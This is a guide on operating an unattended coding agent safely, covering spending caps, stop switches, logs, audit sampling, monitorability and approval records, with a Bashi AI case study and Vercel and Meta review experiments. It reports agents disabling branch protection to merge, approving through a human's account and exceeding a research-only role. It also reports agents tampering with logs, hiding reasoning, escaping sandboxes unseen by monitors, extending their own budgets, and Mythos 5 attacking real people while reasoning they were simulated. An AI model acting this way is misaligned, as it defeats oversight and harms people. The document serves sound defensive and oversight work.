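Each run starts on a fresh machine, with a model that has no memory of the last run, so the agent has to leave itself notes. Without them, it might try the same failed fix every Monday, or propose a spending rule that finance rejected in May. But a mistaken note, such as "deputies always work in the same department", will mislead the agent on every later run. An instruction hidden in a ticket can also get into the notes and remain there after the machine is gone. The company should store notes with the ticket they concern and keep the old versions. The agent should check the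 broker's records for facts such as whether an email has gone out.

### Preventing duplicates

If two complaints about approvals arrive on the same morning, two runs may edit related code. Git reports a conflict when both change the same lines, but not when one run adds deputies and the other, in a different file, stops loading the leave dates that the deputy rule depends on. A *lock* prevents this by having each run claim the approval code in a shared record before it starts, so that any other run that needs the code waits.

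Locks have to expire, because a crashed run would otherwise hold its lock forever. But a slow run can then lose its lock and keep working. The usual fix is to number the locks and have the release system reject work with an old number. The equipment tool can avoid most of this by allowing one run at a time, since 20 changes at an hour each would fill half of a working week.

Retries can also produce duplicates. Suppose the agent asks the broker to email an employee, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the email went out. If it tries again, the employee may get two emails. With a tool that places orders, a retry might buy two monitors instead of one.

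The standard protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one action, such as "ticket 418, first question". The broker stores each label with its result. If the same label arrives again, the broker returns the stored result without repeating the action. The broker should build the label itself, since an agent that invents a new one for each attempt gets no protection. A duplicate email can still go out if the broker crashes after sending the first one but before storing the result. A rare duplicate email does little harm, but for payments the bank or payment service should check the label too.

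Some engineers don't let an agent contact people on its own. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set Claude Code's auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages.

### Loops and overnight bills

An agent that gets stuck often doesn't crash. Each command looks normal, and only the bill grows.

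*The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night in June when OpenAI's Codex was doing most of the work on about a dozen pull requests for a social app for music fans. Forty-nine test runs failed because of problems with the test data that were unrelated to the changes. By 3 a.m. the testing had used roughly 90% of a $200 quota, even though Meiklejohn was watching. An unattended agent should stop after three failures with the same error message, since a fourth run will probably fail too.

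The website AI Productivity describes an agent that monitored pull requests overnight and cost its user about $6,000. It ran on the most expensive model, with no limit on spending or on how often it repeated its work. A limit of ten repetitions would have kept the cost under $1,500. *The AI Sent to Work Alone Returns with a $6,500 Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that another agent ran up an Amazon cloud bill of $6,531 in May 2026 while trying to index DN42, a hobby network run by volunteers. Its operator shut it down after roughly a day. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, cautions that the story relies on a network member's write-up and the operator's statements.

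Warnings arrive too late to prevent such bills. Kelly notes that Amazon's budget data updates at most three times a day. If the DN42 agent spent its money evenly over 24 hours, a warning eight hours late would have come after it had spent about $2,200. InfoQ (2026) reports that cloud billing alerts usually arrive about a day late. It also describes a team whose chatbot needed only a cheap model and should have cost under $100, but whose access keys worked for every model on Amazon's service.

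A time limit, such as two hours per run, stops an agent that hangs or repeats itself. It doesn't help when the agent is doing useful work that costs too much. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a startup whose agents fixed merge conflicts, outdated libraries and other small problems. The work was safe and the team moved faster, but the charges from AI suppliers kept rising. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months (Fortune, 2026).

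### Spending caps and a stop switch

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should by default cut customers off at a set spending limit, because a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. The main objection is that businesses don't want their software to fail because of a budget, but Willison expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

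Keeping the agent and the equipment tool in separate cloud accounts avoids that choice, because employees can still order chairs if the agent reaches its cap.

Showing a coding agent its budget isn't enough to control its spending. Ramp Labs found that agents ignored the budgets it showed them. It then made the agents decide whether to continue when they reached the limit. When approval was the default, they approved more spending 97% of the time. Ramp Labs is part of a company that sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but there seems to be little reason to let an agent extend its own budget.

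Cloud companies have begun to offer hard caps on spending. Amazon announced monthly limits in September 2026, at first for a limited number of customers. Google's caps pause new use of a service without deleting anything, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Google's caps cover only four services, and customers still pay for anything they use before the cap takes effect.

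A monthly cap on its own can also leave the company without an agent for weeks. If each change costs $30, including review, the equipment agent will spend about $2,500 a month. If the cap is $3,500, an agent stuck in a loop on the first of the month could spend it all. Caps of $300 a day and $100 a run would limit the loss and let the agent start again the next morning. The broker can enforce these caps immediately by adding up the cost of model calls before it allows the next one.

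The *stop switch* must block new triggers, disable the agent's account and shut down its machine, all at once. If it only shut down the machine, the next complaint would start another one. The switch must be outside the agent's control, and only a person should be able to turn the agent back on. The office manager should test the switch every few months, preferably while the agent is in the middle of a task.

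### Signals and alarm limits

The company needs separate signals for the tool's health, the agent's actions and the drift of its work over time. The tool can work perfectly while the agent searches for keys it shouldn't have, and both the tool and the agent's actions can look normal for weeks while the agent's work slowly gets worse.

| What to watch | Signal | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the tool | The made-up request that a script files every ten minutes | Two failures in a row |
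| Health of the tool | Real requests completed | None in three working days |
| Health of the tool | Requests waiting more than three working days | Five at once |
| Agent's actions | Refusals by the action reviewer | Three in one run, or five in a week |
| Agent's actions | Use of the agent's key from any other machine | One |
| Agent's actions | An action in the broker's records that is missing from the agent's log | One |
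| Agent's actions | Spending | $100 in a run, or $300 in a day |
| Drift | Complaints that come back within a month | Nine in a month |
| Drift | Tests deleted or skipped | More than the agent adds over four weeks |
| Drift | Cost per finished change | 50% above the previous quarter |

The table includes completed requests because error counts alone can mislead. When GPT-6 Astra turned off all of Spawn's features, as Willison described, a monitor that looked only for security faults would have shown an improvement.

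The company should record a month of normal work before it settles on these limits, because the available estimates of how often the equipment agent would be refused differ too much to base an alarm on. According to Vorwerck, about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by auto mode. At that rate, around 100 of the equipment agent's runs each year would include one. The proportions from OpenAI's Auto-review implied about 35 refusals a year.

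Drift is slow to detect in a small tool. If four complaints normally come back each month, an alarm set for nine or more will go off by chance in about 2% of months, or once every four years. If the agent gets worse and the average doubles to eight, the alarm will go off in only about 41% of months, so the company will wait two and a half months on average for it to go off. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms.

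### What a useful log records

A log should let someone reconstruct what happened without asking the agent. Here is an entry for one email about the monitor complaint.

| Field | Entry | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket 418, with the name of the employee who filed it | The feedback box |
| Action | Email the requester a question | The broker |
| Credential used | The agent's account, with a key valid for one hour | The service that issues keys |
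| Result | Message accepted at 10:42 | The mail service |
| Reason given | "I need to know who is standing in for the manager" | The agent |

Only the last field comes from the agent. If the agent later writes that it "asked the employee and received confirmation", the log will show the question but no reply.

The reason for an agent's action is worth recording, because ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed but not why. OpenAI records the user's requests, approval decisions, the results of each tool Codex uses, and the connections that network rules allowed or blocked. When security software reports unusual behaviour by Codex, another agent analyses these records for the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or something serious.

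Anthropic logs every automated approval, every tool call and every message between agents. It sends these records, along with the signals behind each decision, to the system its security staff use to search for attacks. Anthropic treats agents as a new kind of *insider threat*, the term for employees who misuse their access, and raises an alert when an agent acts outside its intended role.

An agent's explanation can be wrong even when it sounds careful. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated.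 It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

The agent must not be able to edit its log. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to tamper with their own run records, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The attempts were visible in the agents' written reasoning, and METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. The equipment tool should send each record to a separate account where entries can be added but not changed. The log will also contain employees' names and complaints, so the company needs to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

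Even a complete log helps only if someone searches all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an agent's search of about 141,000 records of model runs. The agent found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, but it missed a set of relevant runs that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other cases as serious. The equipment tool is small enough for a simpler check against the cloud provider's bill, which lists every machine that ran. Each machine should have a matching log.

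### Auditing a sample of changes

Alarms catch only faults that somebody expected. To find others, a developer could read a random sample of the agent's changes after release. A 5% sample of the 1,000 changes a year would be 50 changes, or about one a week.

Assume that five of the 1,000 changes are harmful. Each has a 95% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance of reading at least one is

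1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The developer would therefore miss all five in about three years out of four. They would need to read about 450 changes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five. These figures also depend on the developer recognising every harmful change they read. If they recognise only half, the 23% falls to about 12%.

It helps to read a larger share of the risky changes. Suppose 100 of the year's changes affect approvals, access or email, and the other 900 affect wording and layout. The developer could read 40 of the 100 and 10 of the 900, which takes about as long as reading 50 at random if the changes are similar in length.

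| Where the five harmful changes are | 50 at random | 40 risky and 10 ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Four risky, one ordinary | 23% | 88% |
| Two risky, three ordinary | 23% | 65% |
| All five ordinary | 23% | 5% |

The weighting works well only if the company knows which kinds of changes are dangerous. The release system should decide which changes are risky, based on the files and database tables they affect. If the agent assigned the labels, one mistake could put a harmful change in the group that the developer hardly reads. Harmful changes found among the ordinary ones need more attention than their count alone would justify, because each one stands for about 90 unread changes.

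Anthropic's staff review a risk-weighted sample of its automated approvals. The company also starts each new review agent in *shadow mode*, in which a human must approve the agent's comments until it has earned trust. Staff test the agents by trying to insert malicious changes. Clinton warns that the arrangement degrades if nobody samples the agents' decisions.

### Agents that recognise a test

The *monitorability* of an AI system is how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). Logs and alarms depend on it. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)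 found that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take up to about six minutes. These results are for mathematics rather than software, but many changes to the equipment tool are small, so an agent may need to write very little reasoning while making them. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

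AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off and told it to escape, so the result shows what the model can do, not how often it would try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, which is a good reason to give the equipment agent a strong sandbox even if the company trusts its monitoring.

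Test results have also become harder to interpret. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though this doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower figure. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can simply correct the test results for it.

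The company with the equipment tool has to assume that its agent may behave differently on planted faults and invented tickets than on real work. It can reduce the difference by rewording real complaints and putting them in the ordinary queue, with the release step disconnected. It should also compare refusals, cost and the number of actions between these test runs and real ones. If these differ much, the tests are poor evidence about everyday behaviour, and the audit of released changes is more informative because those changes come from real work.

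OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. The equipment agent's instructions therefore shouldn't draw attention to the monitoring.

The Mythos 5 incident shows the opposite danger, in which a model treats a real situation as a test. The equipment agent deals mostly with invented employees, so it could plausibly mistake a real employee for an invented one. The limits on its access have to work whatever the agent believes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its own incident, the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

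AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Who answers an alarm at night

If ten signals each gave a false alarm on 1% of nights, at least one would go off on about 35 nights a year, and an office manager woken each time would soon turn off the phone.

Software can handle the first response to almost every night-time alarm from the equipment tool. The stop switch pauses the agent, and the release system restores the previous version or, if the tool is showing people records they shouldn't see, takes it offline. The tool can stay offline until morning because nobody needs to order equipment overnight. At Anthropic, Claude begins investigating when an alert arrives, and the company that runs the equipment tool could likewise have an agent investigate and prepare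 a report for the morning. Someone should check that report against the log, since it is also an agent's own account.

An alarm justifies a phone call only if the stop switch hasn't worked or private information may have left the company. Somebody has to be responsible for answering these calls, with a second person to cover holidays and illness. Both need access to the cloud account and one page of instructions, but they don't have to be able to repair the code.

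The company can avoid most of the problem by running the agent only during office hours. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by 5 a.m., according to Vorwerck. Running an agent overnight makes sense for experiments that take all night. The equipment agent makes about four changes a day, and it can finish them while people are in the office to notice if something goes wrong.

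## Recording who approved a change

A log can record what the equipment agent did without recording who decided that the company should accept it. Suppose the finance team notices in December that deputies have approved €9,000 of purchases since the spring, and asks who agreed to that. Most software teams would look up the approval on the pull request, which records an account, a version of the code and a time. This record answers the finance team's question only if a person was using the account.

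### Why companies keep approval records

Approval records can help settle questions like this one. They can also show that the company separates duties, which the payment-card industry's security guidance, reproduced by SECURITM, treats as a protection against errors and fraud.

Auditors also want to see approvals. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent auditor examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' information. A type 1 report covers whether the company's controls are well designed, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a set period.

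The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers software changes in criterion CC8.1. A company has to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement its changes in a way that meets its objectives. Accompanying notes, called *points of focus*, add that authorisation should come before development, that testing and approval should come before release, and that the company should have a process for emergencies. The criterion doesn't prescribe review by two people.

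The guidance has since moved closer to that. In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged, according to EY (2022). The audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, reads the revision as stressing that nobody should approve or test their own work. Under CC6.3, a separate criterion on access, companies should also consider separation of duties, according to Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*. The AICPA doesn't require an assessment of every point of focus, so review by a second person remains one way to meet CC8.1. A company without such a review should still expect an auditor to ask what stops one person from changing the system alone.

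A company may commit to a stricter rule than the criterion sets. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the organisation commits to having changes approved by someone other than the person who made them, and an auditor can then test whether it does so. A supplier's audit cannot replace that test. According to Amp's *Security Reference*, the coding agent Amp is SOC 2 Type II certified, but the certification covers Amp's controls, not how its customers approve their changes.

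The equipment tool would probably fall outside a SOC 2 audit because only the company's own staff use it. METR likewise leaves out software that only indirectly supports its service. Finance would still want to know in December who had approved a change.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

The startup Bashi AI began preparing for a SOC 2 audit after prospective clients asked how it protects their confidential financial documents. As evidence for the audit's CC8.1 criterion, it chose to show that someone other than the author had approved a change. Manji, its technical lead, then examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them (84%) to agents, partly by inference.

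GitHub's records show which account acted, but not whether an agent was using it. To find out, Manji searched about 2,240 saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions for commands that approved or merged a pull request, and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. In a hand check of 30 matches, 29 were right. The transcripts begin on 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

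The company tightened its approval rule in steps. At first, administrators could merge without approval, and usually did. The team began working under the rule on 28 September, but agents kept suspending it until 3 October. The table leaves out 63 automatic library updates.

| Period | Merges | Merges with a valid approval and a passing check |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
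| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 (98%) |

While the rule was enforced, all 263 merges into the main code met it. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from the lead's account, and an agent had submitted it. Typically, one agent session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed and approved it through the lead's login. In 57 of the 71 cases, an agent had also worked on the change itself. GitHub showed each of these as one person's change approved by another person.

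Manji made some of the approval decisions and had an agent pass them on, left others to agents, and kept no record of which were which. Engineers approved the other 192 merges, but these aren't a reliable sample of human review. One engineer described having review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings and deciding what to post.

### How merges got past the rule

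Agents created some of the gaps themselves. On 25 September, one agent extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another agent removed that extension, and it and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings before or after those ten seconds would have found the protection on.

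From 30 September, agents' scripts removed protection before each merge and restored it afterwards, under a recorded emergency procedure for security fixes. Of the 18 merges that failed the rule during the transition, 14 received approval afterwards and four never did.

With protection off, the merge script was the only safeguard left. On 1 October, after a rerun of a failed job, the script read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required check. As a result, it wrongly recorded in the company's log that four merges had passed their tests. Three had a failed test run, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The changes themselves may have been fine, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main code.

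On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. They were part of a redesign that agents had built as a *stack* of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. Only the bottom one led into the main code, and the agent merged each of the other seven into the one below it. Each merge changed the pull request it went into, so six of the seven merged with an approval for an older version. The required check on those six started eight to 11 minutes after the merge, and all six passed.

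These merges broke no company rule, because the rule covered only the main code and releases. The combined change to the main code had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. GitHub cancelled its earlier approval, and an engineer approved the new version and the check passed before the final merge. The protection worked there, but the record can't show how closely the engineer read the combined change.

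In an earlier case, on 19 August, an agent that was supposed only to do research and report back merged two pull requests and opened a new one in place of a third. This did not depend on a gap in the settings. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

Bashi AI mostly responded to mistakes by writing more instructions. Of 45 standing corrections from 21 September to 8 October, three had a mechanism to enforce them and seven had a partial one. The other 35 were only text that later agents might read. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, argues that such text records what a team intends but doesn't enforce it.

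### A rule for checking approvals

Manji turned the company's policy into a test that a script can apply to any merge. A merge passes only if both of these things had happened before it:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the exact version merged.
2. The required check had passed on that same version.

Only each reviewer's latest review counts, and a cancelled approval doesn't count. If the check ran several times, the script uses the latest run that started before the merge. That run must also have finished successfully by the time of the merge.

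The script uses the original events and doesn't rely on GitHub's enforcement, so it also finds merges made during the ten seconds when protection was off. Checking all 786 pull requests takes roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run the script every night.

The rule applies to accounts, so it can't establish whether a person made the decision, what they read or whether they understood it. It also can't show what the required check contained on a particular day, because a check could lose half of its tests and keep the same name.

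Even when an approval is genuine, the record may omit its conditions. In one case, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

Manji also surveyed the two engineers on whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. One gave a rating of 3 out of 5 and the other a 4. Both said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. One had found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though the automatic check had passed. GitHub shows the same approval whether the reviewer tested the change this way or only glanced at it.

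*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools with their suppliers' terms. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk threshold set by the customer. The documentation that Farrag and Saber collected does not describe any record showing that the user evaluated the suggestions.

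The Bashi AI figures come from one company with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. Manji also manages both of the engineers surveyed, which may have made their answers less critical. The transcripts wouldn't show any settings changed through GitHub's website, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The study is strong evidence that a perfect approval record can hide who decided, but it doesn't measure how common this is.

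### Separating agents' approvals from people's

Agents need their own accounts, so that the record at least shows when an agent acted. But on GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them. Manji notes that since September 2026, GitHub's own review agent has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number. A company that simply requires one approval could therefore get it from an agent.

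Course material from Anthropic advises companies to require approval from a *code owner*, someone listed as responsible for particular files. Every file needs an owner, and every owner must be a person whose login no agent can use. Agents can still comment, but their approvals don't count. GitHub should also cancel approvals when new code is pushed, and nobody should be able to bypass the requirement.

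Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, so only people should be able to change these settings. A log should record each change, who made it and why.

The record of a decision also has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. If the equipment agent writes "approved by the head of finance" on a pull request, this shows only that the agent wrote those words. The company should define what an approval means. By one engineer's account, an approval at Bashi AI meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line.

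Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. Manji plans to give the agents separate identities before the audit and to disclose the approvals they submitted.

### Changes that no person approved

The equipment tool doesn't require human approval, so nearly all of its 1,000 changes a year would fail the first half of the rule. The agent could easily make them pass by opening each pull request from one account and approving it from another, but finance still couldn't use the records to answer its question.

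An approval record is better if it has a category for changes that no person approved. The release system, which the agent can't edit, could give every change one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a person | A named person accepted the change before release, using a login that no agent can use. | The rule about deputies |
| No human approval | A written policy allows this kind of change, and it passed the automatic checks. | New wording on the "Submit" button |
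| Emergency | The change went out first. A named person has one working day to accept or undo it. | A fix for a page that shows private notes |
| Unauthorised | No other label applies. | A merge while protection was off |

The entry for the button might read: "No human approval. Allowed by the wording policy, version 3, signed by the head of operations on 2 March. Required check passed at 10:14." If a developer reads the change in a later audit, the system can add "read after release" and the date, but the label "No human approval" should stay.

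The record for the rule about deputies should also show what the person approved. The owner of the spending rules would probably have agreed to a sentence, such as "deputies can approve purchases while a manager is away", and not to the code. Finance could then quickly find out who had agreed to the policy, and would know not to blame that person for a bug in the code.

Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval at all. Changes labeled as emergencies still need a deadline for that approval, or the label will become the easiest way to avoid it.

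It is unclear whether a SOC 2 auditor would accept the second label for a system within the audit's scope. A company could argue that the policy authorises the change and that independent checks approve it. This seems compatible with CC8.1, but it is harder to reconcile with the revised guidance that nobody should approve their own work, particularly if the same model writes and reviews the code.

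### Who is accountable

Someone has to be responsible for changes that no human approved, and suppliers' terms generally assign that responsibility to the customer. GitHub's terms of service make the owner of an automated account ultimately responsible for its actions, according to Farrag and Saber. Cursor's terms make users responsible for the effects of letting it run code without review. It isn't fair to blame the employee who filed the ticket, because that employee asked for the change but didn't decide to release it.

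The office manager may be a poor choice, even though the agent's blocked tickets and alarms already go there, because the manager can't judge the code and may have had no say in whether to use an agent. Farrag and Saber cite the researcher Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the nearest person is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

The EU's AI Act contains a useful test for choosing someone else. It requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber note that the Act doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk, but the test still makes sense for the equipment tool.

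By that test, the accountable person should be the head of operations, if they can pay for a developer's advice, narrow the agent's permissions and switch it off. They sign the policy and are accountable for every change released under it and for any faults in those changes, including faults that nobody has found yet. The owner of the spending rules is accountable for decisions about spending, and the office manager is accountable for passing on alarms. If the head of operations leaves, the release system should hold any change that lacks human approval until a successor has signed the policy.

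## Deciding when to remove the human sign-off

The head of operations who signs the equipment tool's policy has to decide which changes no longer need a person's approval. Many organisations seem to have stopped relying on people without setting such a policy. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey.

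### What a human review is worth

A review pays for itself if

cost of the review < q × c × L,

where q is the chance that the change would do harm without the review, c is the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, and L is the average loss from a harmful change.

Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes reviewing each change, which costs the company $30. If 0.5% of changes are harmful (q = 0.005) and the developer catches 30% of those, review saves money only if the average harmful change would cost more than $20,000 (30 ÷ (0.005 × 0.3)). A broken button or a duplicate reminder would cost far less. Over a year with 1,000 changes, the company would spend $30,000 on reviews to stop an average of 1.5 of the five harmful ones.

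Whether to remove the sign-off depends on the kind of change. Suppose again that 900 changes a year affect wording and layout, with a q of 0.02%, and 100 affect access and approvals, with a q of 2%. Review is worth its cost if the average loss exceeds $500,000 for a wording or layout change, or $5,000 for an access or approval change. If the developer reviews only the 100 access and approval changes, the annual cost falls from $30,000 to $3,000, and the reviews still stop over 90% of the harmful changes that reviewing everything would stop.

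The formula leaves out the time spent waiting for a reviewer and the value of colleagues learning about the code. The 30% is also a guess, which the company could check by giving the developer some changes with planted faults to review.

### Losses too rare to average

L is the hardest number to estimate because a few very large losses can account for most of it. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Many are routine, but a small fraction cause severe incidents. The company used to ban all changes during busy periods such as the holiday season but recently moved to a system that weighs risk against productivity.

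Suppose 199 out of 200 harmful changes to the equipment tool cost $500 each, and the other one lets an attacker into the company's systems and costs $4 million. The true average loss is about $20,500. But with five harmful changes a year, the company has a 78% chance of going ten years without the $4 million loss. The average loss in its records would then be $500, and using that figure in the formula would lead the company to stop reviewing.

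If the company kept the reviews, it would still lose an average of about $72,000 a year, because the developer misses 70% of harmful changes. The reviews would save only slightly more than they cost.

Limiting permissions has a much larger effect. If the limits on email, the staff directory and the backups reduced the worst loss from $4 million to $20,000, the average loss would fall to about $600 and a review would be worth about 90 cents. The company should therefore limit the worst loss before using the formula. Where it can't, it should keep human sign-off for that kind of change, however good the agent's record is.

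### Vercel's experiment

Vercel tested when to remove human sign-off on its largest code repository, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that the repository gets over 400 pull requests a week. Every one used to need a person's approval, and the average wait for a merge was 29 hours. More than half of the pull requests were approved without comments, and 18% were approved in under five minutes.

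Vercel had one of Google's Gemini models label each change as high or low risk, for about five cents per assessment. High-risk changes, which affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, still need a human reviewer. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, reorganised code and features that are still switched off. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to files with designated owners need human review.

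Vercel decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system.

Vercel ran the experiment in three phases. In the first, the model labelled changes without affecting how they merged, and Vercel spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions. In the second, the agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, the agent approved low-risk changes itself. Engineers could still ask for a review, and 43% of low-risk changes got one.

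| Low-risk changes | Number | Reverted | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged without review | 671 | 0 | 0.5 hours |
| Reviewed by choice | 513 | 2 (0.39%) | 2.3 hours |

Across the repository, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Only one of the changes rolled back during the experiment had caused an incident. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

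Phamous and colleagues also argue that compliance frameworks require a consistent, documented process for authorising, testing and approving changes, but not review by a person. Under the old process, 52% of approvals had no written explanation, and now every change has a risk assessment. Vercel says it remained compliant with SOC 2 throughout. The argument fits the wording of the SOC 2 criterion on software changes. It is harder to apply to the equipment tool, because agents would both submit and approve the changes, whereas Vercel's engineers still submitted the changes that the agent approved.

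### How far Vercel's result goes

The experiment is good evidence that Vercel lost little by dropping reviews that rarely produced a comment, but much weaker evidence about rare harm. Vercel's upper limit for the revert rate of unreviewed changes is 0.6%, which would allow six reverts a year in the equipment tool. The revert rate also includes only faults that somebody noticed and decided to undo.

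Vercel's result doesn't show that skipping review makes changes safer. Vercel did not assign changes to the two groups at random. The reviewed group consists of low-risk changes that got a review even though they didn't need one. Engineers probably ask for reviews when a change worries them, so the unreviewed changes may have been easier. Even if the groups had been equally risky, there was about a 19% chance that both reverts would fall in the reviewed group.

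The stop conditions were also loose. The 5.1% limit would have allowed 34 reverts if applied to the 671 unreviewed changes alone, although Vercel also used a stricter safety threshold of 1%.

The risk model is a weak point too. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so 7 or 8% of them can merge unread. At that rate, the equipment agent would release seven or eight of its 100 risky changes a year without review. An attacker would want the model to label a dangerous change as low risk. That would be worse than the approval of one low-risk change, which Phamous and colleagues say is the worst outcome of a successful attack on the model.

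People at Vercel still chose what to build, so the experiment doesn't test an agent that finds its own work. Vercel also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the reviewing agent and the service that connects to the risk model.

### What other companies have found

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviews are reverted a third as often as other changes and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often.

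Much of this difference probably comes from selection, because the system accepts only changes that look fairly safe. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With that score, flagged changes would cause incidents about 13 times as often as unflagged ones, even if review had no effect. Meta's engineers also evaluated their own system.

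Meta's rules for letting its coding agent merge changes without review are more useful to a small company. The agent works from standing instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code, and Meta judges each set of instructions separately. To qualify, a set needs 60 days with no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta caps how many of these changes can merge each day and holds approved changes for a while so that a person can still reject them. It can also permanently exclude instructions that have caused an incident. Meta has loosened its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and says that safety did not get worse.

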